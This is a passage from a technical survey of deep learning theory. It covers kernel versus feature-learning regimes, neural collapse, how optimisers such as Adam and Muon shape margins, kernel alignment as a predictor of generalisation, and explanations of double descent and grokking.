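The difference comes from the size of the margin. A network with trained hidden weights can point all its units along the r relevant dimensions, so its margin does not depend on the number of irrelevant dimensions. In the kernel norm, the units are spread evenly over all d dimensions, so few of them lie close to the relevant subspace, and relying on those few makes the norm large.

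Since these are upper bounds, they do not prove that the kernel classifier does worse. Chizat and Bach compared the two kinds of training experimentally, using ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units. The first two input coordinates placed each example in one of nine small discs on a 3-by-3 grid. Each disc had a randomly chosen class, and all other coordinates were noise. They varied the number of examples with d = 15, and then the dimension with n = 256. Averaged over 20 runs, training both layers gave lower test error than training the output layer alone. With two inputs and no noise coordinates, training both layers produced decision boundaries made of straight pieces, while training the output layer alone produced smooth curves.

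The fully trained network's error still depended on d. This is consistent with the bound, because noise coordinates make the inputs longer and so increase R. But the bound is too loose to predict the error. For n = 256 and d = 15, its main term is about 60 even if the unknown constant is 1, whereas an error rate cannot exceed 1.

### One run that passes through both regimes

In another experiment, Chizat and Bach trained both layers of a ReLU network on two-dimensional data, starting from very large weights (standard deviation 40). The classifier first approached the maximum-margin solution for the tangent kernel, then later left it and approached the maximum-margin solution for the variation norm.

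The large starting weights put the network in the kernel regime at first. With the squared loss, training would end in that regime. The logistic loss keeps the weights growing, so they eventually move far from where they started and the linearisation fails. When training stops can therefore determine whether such a network reaches a kernel solution or a feature-learning one.

### Smooth curves and sharp corners under the squared loss

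Jin and Montúfar describe the selected function explicitly for the squared loss, in the setting where training all layers is almost equivalent to training only the output layer. A ReLU unit with one input contributes a straight line with a kink where the unit switches on, so the network's curvature at a point comes from the units with kinks there. Gradient descent selects the exact fit closest to the starting weights, so it adds curvature where this requires the smallest changes to the output weights.

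They prove that, as the width grows, the trained function approaches the function g that fits the data and minimises

∫ (g″(x) − f₀″(x))²/ζ(x) dx

Here f₀ is the network's function before training, and ζ(x) is the density of kinks at x multiplied by the mean squared hidden weight of the units there. The theorem applies to the targets minus a suitable straight line, but the description is approximately right without this adjustment.

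The initialisation thus determines where the function can bend most easily. If hidden weights and biases are uniformly distributed over suitable ranges, ζ is constant over the data, and the change from f₀ is a natural cubic spline, a smooth curve through given points. If the weights and biases are standard normal, ζ is proportional to 1/(1 + x²)², so the same curvature is penalised 25 times as heavily at x = 2 as at x = 0. Stopping training early gives approximately a smoothing spline, which passes near the data points instead of through them and follows them more closely as training continues.

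With several input dimensions and suitable uniform initialisation, training changes f₀ by a weighted sum of the cubed distances |x − xᵢ|³ to the training inputs, plus a linear function. The number of free coefficients depends on the number of examples and input dimensions but not on the width, which helps explain why adding units need not make the fit more irregular.

With an explicit penalty on all the weights, an infinitely wide ReLU network learns a different curve. Savarese and colleagues showed in 2019 that it minimises the integral of |g″| rather than of (g″)². Joining the data points with straight segments achieves this minimum. For the points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), the natural cubic spline predicts 0.31 at x = 0.5, while the straight segments predict 0.5. A sharp corner makes the integral of (g″)² infinite but adds only the change in slope, here 2, to the integral of |g″|. The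 kernel and variation norms differ in the same way.

### Neural collapse

With several classes, training often ends in neural collapse, the regular arrangement of features and output weights mentioned in the first section. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, gave it this name. They trained 480 networks of three architectures on seven image datasets, well past the point where the training error was close to zero. Four things happened together:

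1. The features of all training examples in a class moved towards the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal angles.
3. The output weight vectors approached the class means, up to a common scale.
4. The network's decision approached a simple rule, which is to choose the class with the nearest mean.

The measured cosines between class means converged to −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. This is −0.11 for 10 classes and −0.01 for 100. No arrangement can push all pairs further apart, because if C unit vectors all have cosine q with each other, their sum has squared length C + C(C − 1)q, which cannot be negative, so q is at least −1/(C − 1).

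Most proofs of collapse use a simplified model that optimises each example's feature vector directly instead of computing it from the input. *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* (2023) lists several such proofs for the cross-entropy and squared losses, with either weight decay or limits on the size of the features. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each step, as a ridge penalty would.

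The first property holds in this model because, for fixed output weights, the features of every example in a class solve the same problem, which is to lower the loss while keeping the feature vector short. That problem has exactly one solution, so all examples in the class end up with the same features. The output weights then align with the features because aligned vectors give the same predictions with a smaller total length, as in the two-layer networks above.

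### How the optimiser affects collapse

Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* that the optimiser also matters. They track the sum of the output weight vectors over all classes, which should be zero in a collapsed network because the centred class means add up to zero. Under cross-entropy, the gradients for the different classes cancel in this sum, so only weight decay can change it. They prove that with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and weight decay, the sum shrinks exponentially, whatever network computes the features.

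Optimisers such as Adam rescale each entry of the gradient, which breaks the cancellation. For example, the entries −0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 add up to zero, but their signs add up to 1. Zhao and colleagues study the extreme case in the free-feature model, keeping only the signs. If weight decay is added to the gradient (coupled, as in Adam), the sum first grows and then vanishes as the learning rate falls. If weight decay acts on the weights directly (decoupled, as in AdamW), the sum settles at a positive value.

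They trained about 3,900 networks on small image datasets. The table shows final values for a ResNet9 on FashionMNIST, where lower numbers mean stronger collapse.

| Optimiser | Sum of output weights | Spread within classes | Deviation from equal angles | Mismatch of weights and means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, coupled decay | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| SGD, decoupled decay | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
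| Adam | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | 5.33 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The sum should eventually vanish in the second row too, so that row shows how far a finite run can be from its theoretical limit. Momentum, which adds a running average of past gradients to each step, probably explains the gap between the first two rows. With a momentum of 0.9, coupled decay shrinks the sum about ten times as fast as decoupled decay at the same learning rate.

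Zhao and colleagues conclude that weight decay is essential for collapse in training runs of practical length. But collapse only requires the sum to vanish relative to the size of the output weights, which can grow indefinitely without weight decay, so collapse remains possible in the long run. This fits a 2021 result by Ji and colleagues, who showed collapse without weight decay in a simplified model.

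### Collapse without good generalisation

Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy and robustness improved as collapse progressed, and argued that collapse improves generalisation. However, collapse on the training set cannot guarantee good predictions on new examples. The free-feature proofs do not use the inputs, so they imply the same arrangement even when labels are assigned at random.

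Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, distinguish collapse on training examples from collapse on test examples. In their experiments, including a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, collapse often occurred on the training examples but not on the test examples. Full collapse of test examples onto the correct class means would imply the best possible classifier, even after training on only ten examples, so it is unrealistic. Larger training sets brought test features closer to collapse but weakened collapse on the training set.

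Collapse is not necessary for good generalisation either. Hui and colleagues point out that networks trained for less than one pass through a large dataset do not collapse, yet can match the test performance of networks that fit their training data completely. Conversely, the review *Neural Collapse* (2022) describes experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which ResNet18 networks trained with three different optimisers all collapsed on the training set but differed in test performance.

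Hui and colleagues also found cases where more collapse made the features less useful for a new task. This is expected if the new task depends on differences within the old classes. For example, if all pictures of dogs have the same features, no output layer can use those features to distinguish breeds. The evidence supports their view that collapse mainly describes how a network fits its training data.

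### Spectral optimisers change the norm

When the output layer has several outputs, its weights form a matrix, whose size can be measured by different norms. Gradient descent maximises the margin for a given Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Spectral gradient descent replaces the gradient matrix UΣVᵀ with UVᵀ, which sets all its nonzero singular values to 1. Fan and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier on fixed features, this method maximises the margin for a given spectral norm, the largest singular value. Adam without its stabilising constant maximises the margin for a given largest absolute entry.

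*From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) gives an example in which minimising the Frobenius norm and minimising the spectral norm lead to different weights. The only training example is the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, and the prediction is 2w₁ + w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the diagonal weights. Among the weights that reach a margin of 1, w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.2 have the smallest Frobenius norm, while w₁ = w₂ = 1/3 has the smallest spectral norm.

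In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) extend such results to networks in which all layers train. Muon is a recent optimiser for weight matrices that combines momentum with an approximation of the spectral step. They assume exact spectral steps, smooth activation functions, a decaying learning rate and weights whose direction converges. The limiting direction then satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin in the optimiser's norm, but need not be the global maximum. In two-layer networks that classified 2,048 MNIST digits as even or odd, gradient descent, sign-based methods and Muon each achieved the largest margin in its own norm.

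In practice, Muon approximates UVᵀ by dividing the gradient by its norm plus a small constant ε, then applying a polynomial a fixed number of times. Wu and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers, this eventually selects the Frobenius solution, just like gradient descent. As training proceeds, the gradient becomes much smaller than ε, so dividing by the norm plus ε is almost the same as dividing by ε. The polynomial is nearly linear for such small inputs, so the update becomes proportional to the gradient.

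Ordinary training may stop far short of this limit. With the default settings (ε = 10⁻⁷ and five applications of the polynomial), the update becomes nearly proportional to the gradient only once the gradient norm is well below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Fan and colleagues saw a similar switch with Adam, whose solutions first moved towards the margin for Adam's own norm and then, only after unrealistically long training, towards the margin for gradient descent's norm. If ε is zero, the direction can match neither solution. In the diagonal example, five applications of Muon's polynomial give a ratio w₁/w₂ between 0.56 and 0.75, compared with 2 for the Frobenius solution and 1 for the spectral one.

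### When spectral steps help or hurt

Equalising the singular values can help with rare classes. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) finds that spectral gradient descent learns all the principal components of the data at the same rate, whereas gradient descent learns the strong ones first. In imbalanced data, the weaker components can correspond to minority groups. However, Adam generalised only slightly worse than Muon in some of these experiments and better in others.

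Equalising can also amplify noise. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, 2026) studies a linear classifier whose inputs are matrices. Each input contains a signal shared by its class and a "shortcut", a rank-one pattern unique to that example, which the classifier can use to memorise a wrong label. One simulation used 100 examples and gave each label a 45% chance of being flipped.

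When all the shortcuts shared one singular direction, spectral descent classified new examples almost perfectly, while gradient descent stayed close to chance. The shortcuts then form one large singular value that dominates the gradient, but a spectral step gives it the same weight as the signal. When the shortcuts pointed in many directions, gradient descent did substantially better. In that case each shortcut has its own small singular value, and the spectral step raises them all to the size of the signal.

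The length of training also matters. Braun and colleagues prove that a single spectral step can fit every training label, including the flipped ones, and still generalise better than the solution that longer training reaches. At the first step, correctly labelled examples outnumber flipped ones, so the signal remains in the gradient and the spectral step gives it full weight. As training continues, each flipped example contributes more to the gradient than a correctly labelled one because its margin is smaller, until the two groups' contributions to the signal nearly cancel. For the simulation with dispersed shortcuts, the leading-order formula gives the signal a weight of about 0.003 in the final direction, compared with 1 after the first step.

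## Does alignment predict generalisation?

High target alignment helps regression with a fixed kernel, so we might expect a network to generalise better too if its kernel becomes more aligned with the target during training.

### Trained kernels turn towards their labels

Baratin, George and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, followed the tangent kernel of image classifiers through training. They compared it with the labels using the target alignment from the first section, after subtracting the average from the features. With two classes, a feature kernel scores high when examples of the same class have more similar features than examples of different classes, as *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) points out. To see how many directions the kernel uses, Baratin and colleagues computed its effective rank,

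exp(−Σᵢ μᵢ ln μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the share of eigenvalue i in the sum of all eigenvalues. Three equal eigenvalues have an effective rank of 3, while eigenvalues of 10, 1 and 0.1 have an effective rank of 1.4.

In a VGG-19 network trained on CIFAR-10, the average eigenvalue grew more than a hundredfold by the time training accuracy reached 100%, and the largest eigenvalues grew fastest. The effective rank fell to less than a tenth of its initial value, and the top 40 of 1,000 eigenvalues came to make up more than 70% of the total. Alignment with the labels also rose. Baratin and colleagues interpret this as compression, in which a very large model adjusts its predictions mainly along a few useful directions.

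Experiments with random labels support a link between alignment and generalisation. When a large share of the training labels was random, the effective rank fell while test accuracy was rising, then rose again once the network began to overfit. In another experiment, the training set combined 10,000 correctly labelled digits with 1,000 randomly labelled ones. The kernel aligned sooner and more strongly with the correct labels than with the random ones.

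Shan and Bordelon (2021), in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, explain alignment as a way to train faster. They study a simplified model whose features change by gradient descent so as to make the next training step more effective. If g is the rate at which the features learn, the matrix K + g·rrᵀ stays constant. The residual r starts at y and ends at zero, so the final kernel is

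K₀ + g·yyᵀ

Alignment also sped up training in real networks. A ReLU network learning to separate odd from even MNIST digits fitted its training data faster than its initial kernel could, even after Shan and Bordelon scaled that kernel up to the size of the final one.

But the same argument applies to random labels. For 100 examples labelled +1 or −1 at random, a starting kernel equal to the identity matrix has an alignment of 0.1 with the labels. With g = 0.1, the final alignment is 0.74, although the network can do no better than chance on new examples. Shan and Bordelon assume random labels in their theory of two-layer ReLU networks with one output. In that theory, the feature kernel grows much faster along the label vector than in a typical direction, while the hidden layer's part of the tangent kernel grows equally in all directions. They measured alignment only on training examples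 and left its effect on generalisation to future work.

### Alignment and accuracy in 36 networks

Canatar and Pehlevan (2022), in *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, compared alignment with test accuracy. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with different optimisers and batch sizes, and with or without skip connections and data augmentation (random alterations of the training images). They kept the 36 networks that exceeded 95% training accuracy, whose test accuracy ranged from 58.2% to 94.7%.

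| Alignment of feature kernels with labels | Correlation with test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last hidden layer, training images | 0.53 |
| Last hidden layer, test images | 0.85 |
| Average over layers, training images | 0.83 |
| Average over layers, test images | 0.92 |

The alignment of the last hidden layer on the training images is the weakest predictor of generalisation. One network had nearly perfect alignment in its last two layers but a test accuracy of only 75.2%. Neural collapse produces such alignment on the training set whether or not the network generalises.

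Averaging alignment over all layers works much better, even on training images. However, Canatar and Pehlevan thought of averaging after inspecting three of the same 36 networks, so it still needs to be tested on new ones. The training recipe also explains much of the variation in test accuracy. Whether a network was trained with data augmentation had a correlation of 0.81 with test accuracy, almost as high as the layer average on training images. Momentum had a correlation of 0.94 with last-layer alignment on training images but only 0.45 with test accuracy.

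### The neural feature ansatz

Another line of work compares a layer's weights with the function that the network computes. For the first layer, the matrix WᵀW describes how strongly the hidden units respond to each input direction. The average gradient outer product,

G = average over examples of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ

describes how strongly the prediction responds. Here ∇f(x) lists the sensitivity of the prediction to each input coordinate. The neural feature ansatz is the conjecture that in trained networks WᵀW is proportional to G, or to a power of G. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, measure the agreement by

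trace(WᵀWG)/√(trace((WᵀW)²) × trace(G²))

which is 1 when the two matrices are proportional.

They then restate the conjecture as alignment between weights and gradients. In a two-layer network, the prediction's sensitivity to the input of hidden unit j is aⱼσ′(wⱼ·x). If P is the average outer product of these sensitivities, then G = WᵀPW. The agreement is therefore high when the left singular vectors of W match the leading eigenvectors of P. In a linear network, P is aaᵀ, so the conjecture amounts to alignment between the two layers.

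In the linear case, the measure also distinguishes the two training regimes. In a wide network with random hidden weights, WᵀW is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and G = bbᵀ, where b = Wᵀa. The agreement is then 1/√d, where d is the number of input dimensions, or 0.1 for d = 100. In the kernel regime it stays there even after the network has fitted its data. A network that starts from small weights ends with W ≈ auᵀ, so WᵀW and G are both proportional to uuᵀ and the agreement is 1. This holds for any direction u, including one learned from noise.

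Beaglehole and colleagues found an agreement of 0.93 in a nonlinear network trained to fit a sum of products of neighbouring inputs among the first five. Replacing P with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors lowered the agreement to 0.53.

Gradient descent tends to produce this agreement from the first step. Let X be the matrix of inputs, R the diagonal matrix of residuals, and M the n × n matrix of inner products between the examples' sensitivity vectors. Up to constants, the first change in the weights, ΔW, satisfies

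ΔWᵀΔW = XᵀRMRX

ΔWᵀPΔW = XᵀRM²RX

The two differ only in the power of M, and M and M² have the same eigenvectors. For inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and a target with a linear part, Beaglehole and colleagues prove that the agreement between these two matrices tends to 1 as the network and the dataset grow. They also construct datasets for which the agreement is low.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the conjecture with an exact equation for networks trained with weight decay. When training has converged, the gradient with respect to W is zero. For the squared loss averaged over examples and a penalty of λ/2 times the squared weights, multiplying this condition by Wᵀ gives

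WᵀW = (1/nλ) Σᵢ rᵢ∇f(xᵢ)xᵢᵀ

In five-layer ReLU networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two sides of this equation generally matched more closely than those of the ansatz. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed cases where the ansatz provably fails. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) reports a set of ReLU networks in which 83% to 90% of G lay in the input directions relevant to the task, but only 29% to 50% of the squared weights did. The squared weights therefore cannot be simply proportional to G in these networks, although they might still be proportional to a power of G.

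The equation at convergence holds for any labels, including random ones. A close match therefore indicates that training has finished, but does not indicate how well the network will perform on new data.

Using such features in a kernel method gives better evidence that they help. A recursive feature machine fits a kernel regression, computes G from the result, transforms the inputs by a power of G and repeats. Boix-Adsera and colleagues report that this method averaged 85.1% test accuracy over 120 tabular datasets, compared with 83.7% for the same kernel on untransformed inputs. Using their own equation in place of the ansatz gave 85.2%. The improvement is modest, but only the learned transformation can explain it.

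### Strength and quality

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, argue that existing theories measure the strength of feature learning, meaning how much the representation changes. They define its quality by how much the network gains over a kernel method:

gap = test error of regression with the tangent kernel − test error of the network

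On some tasks this gap opens suddenly as the training set grows. One target was a staircase function of 30 inputs, each +1 or −1. Like the earlier target x₁ + x₁x₂, a staircase function is a sum of products, each of which introduces at least one new variable. Beyond about 1,000 examples, the network's error was orders of magnitude lower than the kernel's. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network and its kernel had similar learning curves up to about 10,000 examples.

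Göring and colleagues tested the measures of strength by training the same networks on true labels and on shuffled ones. Shuffled labels cannot be predicted, so any measure that tracks quality should distinguish the two cases. The change in the tangent kernel during training did not distinguish them for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. On the staircase function, this change increased at around 3,000 examples with true labels but not with shuffled ones. The difference disappeared when Göring and colleagues rescaled the network's output using a scale parameter of 0.01, and they report that the test error hardly changed.

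Despite this last result, a network must change its tangent kernel to outperform it, because the gap would be zero if the kernel stayed constant. The rescaling removed the difference between true and shuffled labels in one summary number. The paper's account of the test errors also appears inconsistent. It describes the learning curves for true and shuffled labels as indistinguishable after rescaling, which cannot be right if the error on true labels stayed low.

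A measure based on the feature kernel predicted generalisation no better. Göring and colleagues counted how many leading eigenfunctions they needed to reproduce 95% of the trained network's function. The count was similar for true and shuffled labels on both tasks. But the test loss of one network with 20,000 staircase examples was 0.0000002 for true labels and 6.4 for shuffled ones.

Comparing true with shuffled labels is a demanding test, and a measure that fails it might still rank networks trained on the same true labels by how well they generalise. Some measures pass. In Yunis's experiments, described earlier, the alignment between middle layers lasted with true labels and faded with random ones.

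In theory, one gradient step adds a spike to every feature kernel of a deep linear network, but the spike doesn't always improve generalisation. Bhandarkar and Hanin show that ridge regression on the new kernel gives the old predictions multiplied by a constant of at least 1, which undoes some of the ridge's shrinkage but also amplifies noise. Suppose there are five input dimensions per example and one direction has an extra variance of 10. The step is then guaranteed to beat the best ordinary ridge regression if the target's squared coefficient along that direction is between 0.13 and 0.48 times the noise variance. If the direction is unrelated to the target, the kernel still gains a spike, but the step never beats the best ordinary ridge regression.

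In *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) also propose a measure of how rich training is that does not use accuracy. It depends on how few dimensions the features come to occupy. They stress that richer training does not always improve predictions.

### When feature learning is too strong

Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, tested whether stronger feature learning keeps improving accuracy. They trained a VGG-19 and three ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a range of learning rates and output multipliers γ, where a smaller γ means stronger feature learning. They kept only settings in which all three runs exceeded 99% training accuracy, so failure to fit the training data cannot explain the differences between settings.

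Every network did best at an intermediate multiplier. On CIFAR-100, one network reached a test accuracy of 53.57% when only the learning rate was tuned, at the default γ = 1, and 59.76% with γ = 1/16. Choosing the best multiplier helped more on harder tasks, which Yeom and colleagues created by varying synthetic dog pictures along more dimensions. All these figures are peak test accuracies, so they show what a network could achieve if its user knew the best multiplier and stopping time. Without test data, the user would have to choose both using a separate validation set.

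To explain the optimum, Yeom and colleagues analyse a two-layer ReLU network trained with the logistic loss on two Gaussian clouds centred at s and −s. They vary the strength of feature learning by changing the size α of the initial weights. When α is small, the hidden units align before the loss falls, as in the earlier ReLU example. Units that respond to the positive class turn towards the average positive training example, x̄, leaving an angle proportional to √α. This angle then changes little until training reaches its target loss.

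The sample mean x̄ is only an estimate of s. With 100 positive examples in 100 dimensions, a centre of length 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.5 in each coordinate, x̄ typically lies about 27° away from s. A classifier pointing along x̄ then misclassifies 3.7% of new examples, compared with 2.3% for one pointing along s. With 10,000 examples, the angle is about 3° and the two error rates are almost equal.

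Their theorem considers the cone of all directions at least as close to x̄ as the network's own direction. It splits the network's error above the best possible into two parts:

- Over-alignment is the excess error of the best direction inside the cone. It falls as α grows, and is zero once the cone is wide enough to contain s.
- Over-fitting is the difference between the network's error and that of the best direction in the cone. The theorem's upper limit on this part rises with α, because a wider cone contains more bad directions.

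The sum can therefore be smallest at an intermediate α. Because the sum is only an upper bound on the error, this does not prove that the error itself has a minimum there. In this data model, x̄ is the maximum-likelihood estimate of s, so stopping short of x̄ helps a network only if it happens to stop on the side nearer to s. Yeom and colleagues nevertheless found the lowest error at an intermediate α in simulations.

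The theorem also requires any two training examples from the same class to point in broadly similar directions, and any two from different classes to point in broadly opposite directions. Real images do not generally meet this condition. With abundant data, the trade-off disappears because x̄ approaches s and the best α tends to zero.

### Forecasting without test data

Measures that use the true target do follow the test error. On the staircase task, Göring and colleagues also counted the eigenfunctions needed to reproduce the target instead of the trained network's function, and this count correlated strongly with the test error. Alignment on test images was also the better predictor in Canatar and Pehlevan's networks. But both calculations need correct answers for inputs outside the training set, and with those the test error can be measured directly. The measures are still useful for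 explaining an error, for example by locating the layer in which alignment is poor.

The training labels can support a forecast if the kernel did not depend on them. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) starts from a known result for two-layer ReLU networks in the kernel regime, which limits the test loss to

√(2yᵀK⁻¹y/n)

where K is the fixed kernel of the kernel regime. The quantity yᵀK⁻¹y is small when the labels lie along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. It is also the squared length of the minimum-norm fit, and bounds based on that length failed in the tests by Wei and colleagues.

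The formula is not valid for the kernel of a trained network, because training has already fitted that kernel to the labels. In the earlier example with 100 random labels, the bound is 1.41 for the starting kernel and 0.43 for the final one, although the labels are as unpredictable as before. Generalised cross-validation avoided this problem in the experiments of Wei and colleagues because their features came from random weights or from pretraining on other data.

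Takeuchi's information criterion is a classical estimate of the difference between training and test loss that uses only the training run. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) tested it on more than 5,000 networks with 12 architectures. The estimate correlated well with the actual difference in conditions close to the kernel regime, where feature learning matters least.

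Baratin and colleagues instead multiply the length of each weight update by the square root of the sum of the tangent kernel's eigenvalues, then add up these products over all training steps. This total tracked the gap between training and test performance as they varied the network's width or the share of wrong labels. It has no alignment term, so alignment can lower it only indirectly, by letting the network fit its data with smaller updates.

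Yeom and colleagues come closest to a forecast about feature learning itself. Their theory suggests that the best output multiplier is proportional to 1/(n²m), where n is the number of training examples and m is the width, so doubling the width should halve it and doubling the dataset should divide it by four. Once the best multiplier for a small network has been found using validation data, the rule can be used to estimate the value for a larger network before training it. The best multipliers they measured in plain five-layer convolutional networks closely followed the rule, but they leave extending it to more complex architectures to future work.

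## Grokking and double descent: features and output layer at different speeds

Within a training run, test accuracy usually improves as the network learns its training data, but grokking and epoch-wise double descent are exceptions. In grokking, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022, training accuracy reaches nearly 100% early, while test accuracy stays low until much later. In epoch-wise double descent, the training loss falls steadily, but the test error falls, rises and then falls again. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.) Both patterns can arise when a network learns different parts of a solution at different speeds.

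### Two U-shaped curves

Double descent over time can occur even when the features are fixed. If the labels are noisy, the error along each direction can fall and then rise, as in the earlier discussion of early stopping. In *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, Heckel and Yilmaz (2020) prove that in linear regression with many more examples than features, the test error is close to the sum of these U-shaped curves. If the features differ in scale, the curves reach their lowest points at different times, and the sum can fall twice.

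In the next table, two features carry signals of power 1 and 2, and gradient flow learns them at rates 1 and 0.001. Fitting the noise completely adds an error of 1 along each feature.

| Time | Error, fast feature | Error, slow feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 2.97 |
| 1,100 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| End | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

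By t = 5, the model has fitted the noise along the fast feature but has learned almost nothing about the slow one. If the slow feature had a larger step size, so that both curves reached their lowest points at the same time, the best total error would be 1.17 instead of 1.67.

Double descent can also arise when layers, rather than features, learn at different speeds. Heckel and Yilmaz trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels randomised. The convolutional layers learned faster than the output layer in a five-layer convolutional network, and the later layers learned faster than the early ones in a ResNet-18. Adjusting the layers' step sizes removed the double descent in both networks and lowered the test error at the best stopping time.

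Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, give a similar explanation for a linear model, in which slow features start to fit while fast ones overfit. Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, add that the effect needs a minimum amount of label noise. Removing the slow features from the inputs eliminated double descent but made generalisation worse, so those features carried useful information.

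### Grokking as a late change of features

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues attribute grokking to delayed feature learning. The network first fits its training data in the kernel regime, using a tangent kernel that suits the target poorly. It generalises only later, when its features change.

Their main experiment uses a two-layer network whose output weights are all frozen at 1:

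f(x) = (α/m) Σⱼ σ(wⱼ·x), where σ(h) = h + εh²/2

The target is ½(β·x)², a quadratic function of the input's component along one direction β, and the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1/d in each direction. α is the output multiplier. The constant ε controls how well the initial kernel aligns with the target, since a larger ε gives quadratic functions more weight in that kernel.

At the start of training, the kernel's eigenvalue is 1/d for linear functions but only of order 1/d² for quadratic ones. A network in the kernel regime therefore fits the training labels largely with linear functions, although the target has no linear part. This fits the training examples but worsens predictions on new inputs.

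The network's function shows when this changes. If w̄ is the average of the hidden weight vectors and M is the average of wⱼwⱼᵀ, then

f(x) = αw̄·x + (αε/2)xᵀMx

The linear part adds α²|w̄|²/d to the test error. The rest of the error is zero when αεM equals ββᵀ. In a run with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, the linear part grew first and raised the test loss. The test loss fell after about 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, when M began to align with β.

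A larger α lengthened the delay, and a small enough α removed it. In the limit of infinite α, the network keeps its initial kernel and never generalises well. A smaller ε also lengthened the delay, but it lowered the final test loss because the poor initial kernel forced the network to learn better features.

Grokking also depends on the number of examples. Like other fixed features, the initial kernel needs order d² examples to learn a quadratic target, far more than a network that learns features needs. Grokking can occur when the number of examples is between these two requirements. With too few examples the network never generalises, and with very many the training and test losses fall together.

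In another test, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues replaced the labels with an eigenvector of the initial tangent kernel. The network generalised immediately with the leading eigenvector, grokked with the 70th and failed to generalise with the 100th. Changing only α also removed grokking from an MNIST classifier and from a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo a fixed number. *Position* (2025) therefore recommends starting in the feature-learning regime, with smaller weights or outputs relative to the target, instead of relying on long training to reach it.

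### Measuring the features and the output layer separately

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues propose that features improve throughout training, but more slowly than the output layer adapts to the training examples. They split each network into its output layer and an encoder, which computes the features. They then track four kinds of measurement:

- The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of random dimensions onto which one can project the features while keeping the classes linearly separable at least half the time. A lower value means that many different linear classifiers could separate the classes.
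- Four geometric quantities describe each class's spread and dimension, and how similarly the classes are oriented.
- Linear probe accuracy comes from a probe with strong regularisation.
- The target alignment of the feature kernel, computed separately on training and test examples, shows how quickly a new output layer would start to learn.

The researchers trained a fully connected network and a transformer on each of three tasks: addition modulo 113, composing two permutations of five objects, and multiplying three of 40 signs without being told which three. In all six cases, the critical dimension began to fall well before test accuracy began to rise. Roughly 20–80% of its total fall on training examples, and 5–50% on test examples, came before test accuracy rose.

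The test figures are the better evidence, because memorising labels can also make features separate the training examples more clearly, as the earlier experiments with random labels showed. Both ranges include changes from before training accuracy reached 100%. The low end for test examples, 5% of the improvement, is close to what a nearly lazy first phase would produce.

Target alignment was higher on training examples than on test examples before grokking. In the permutation task, this gap peaked around when training accuracy reached 100% and disappeared as test accuracy rose. Chou and colleagues conclude that the output layer's updates favour the training examples. However, the measure uses only the feature kernel and the labels, not the output weights, so the gap equally shows that the features themselves separate training examples better than new ones.

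Runs without grokking had a much smaller gap, but they usually differed from the grokking runs in several ways. For the fully connected network on the permutation task, the comparison run had 10,800 training examples instead of 6,000, and its initial output weights were 100 times smaller. The larger training set alone would probably bring training and test features closer together.

The geometric measurements suggest that architectures improve their features in different ways. As the critical dimension fell, the centres of different classes became more similarly oriented in fully connected networks and less so in transformers. The directions of variation within classes became less aligned in fully connected networks and more aligned in transformers. The paper is inconsistent about whether aligning those directions helps or hurts separability, so the consequences of this difference are unclear.

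### When the training recipe damages the features

Test accuracy can also improve late in training because the training set-up first makes the features worse. Chou and colleagues reproduced a known MNIST example with 1,000 training images and initial weights six times their usual size. Test accuracy eventually reached about 80%, whereas they say a support vector machine easily reaches nearly 98% on the same task. They do not say how many images the support vector machine was trained on, so part of the difference may come from it having more data.

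During the run, before test accuracy rose, the linear probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension increased. The network also had a much larger gap between training and test accuracy than the probe did. Training with normal initial weights and 10,000 images removed both the delay and these signs of damage. Chou and colleagues therefore call the delayed rise in test accuracy spurious grokking.

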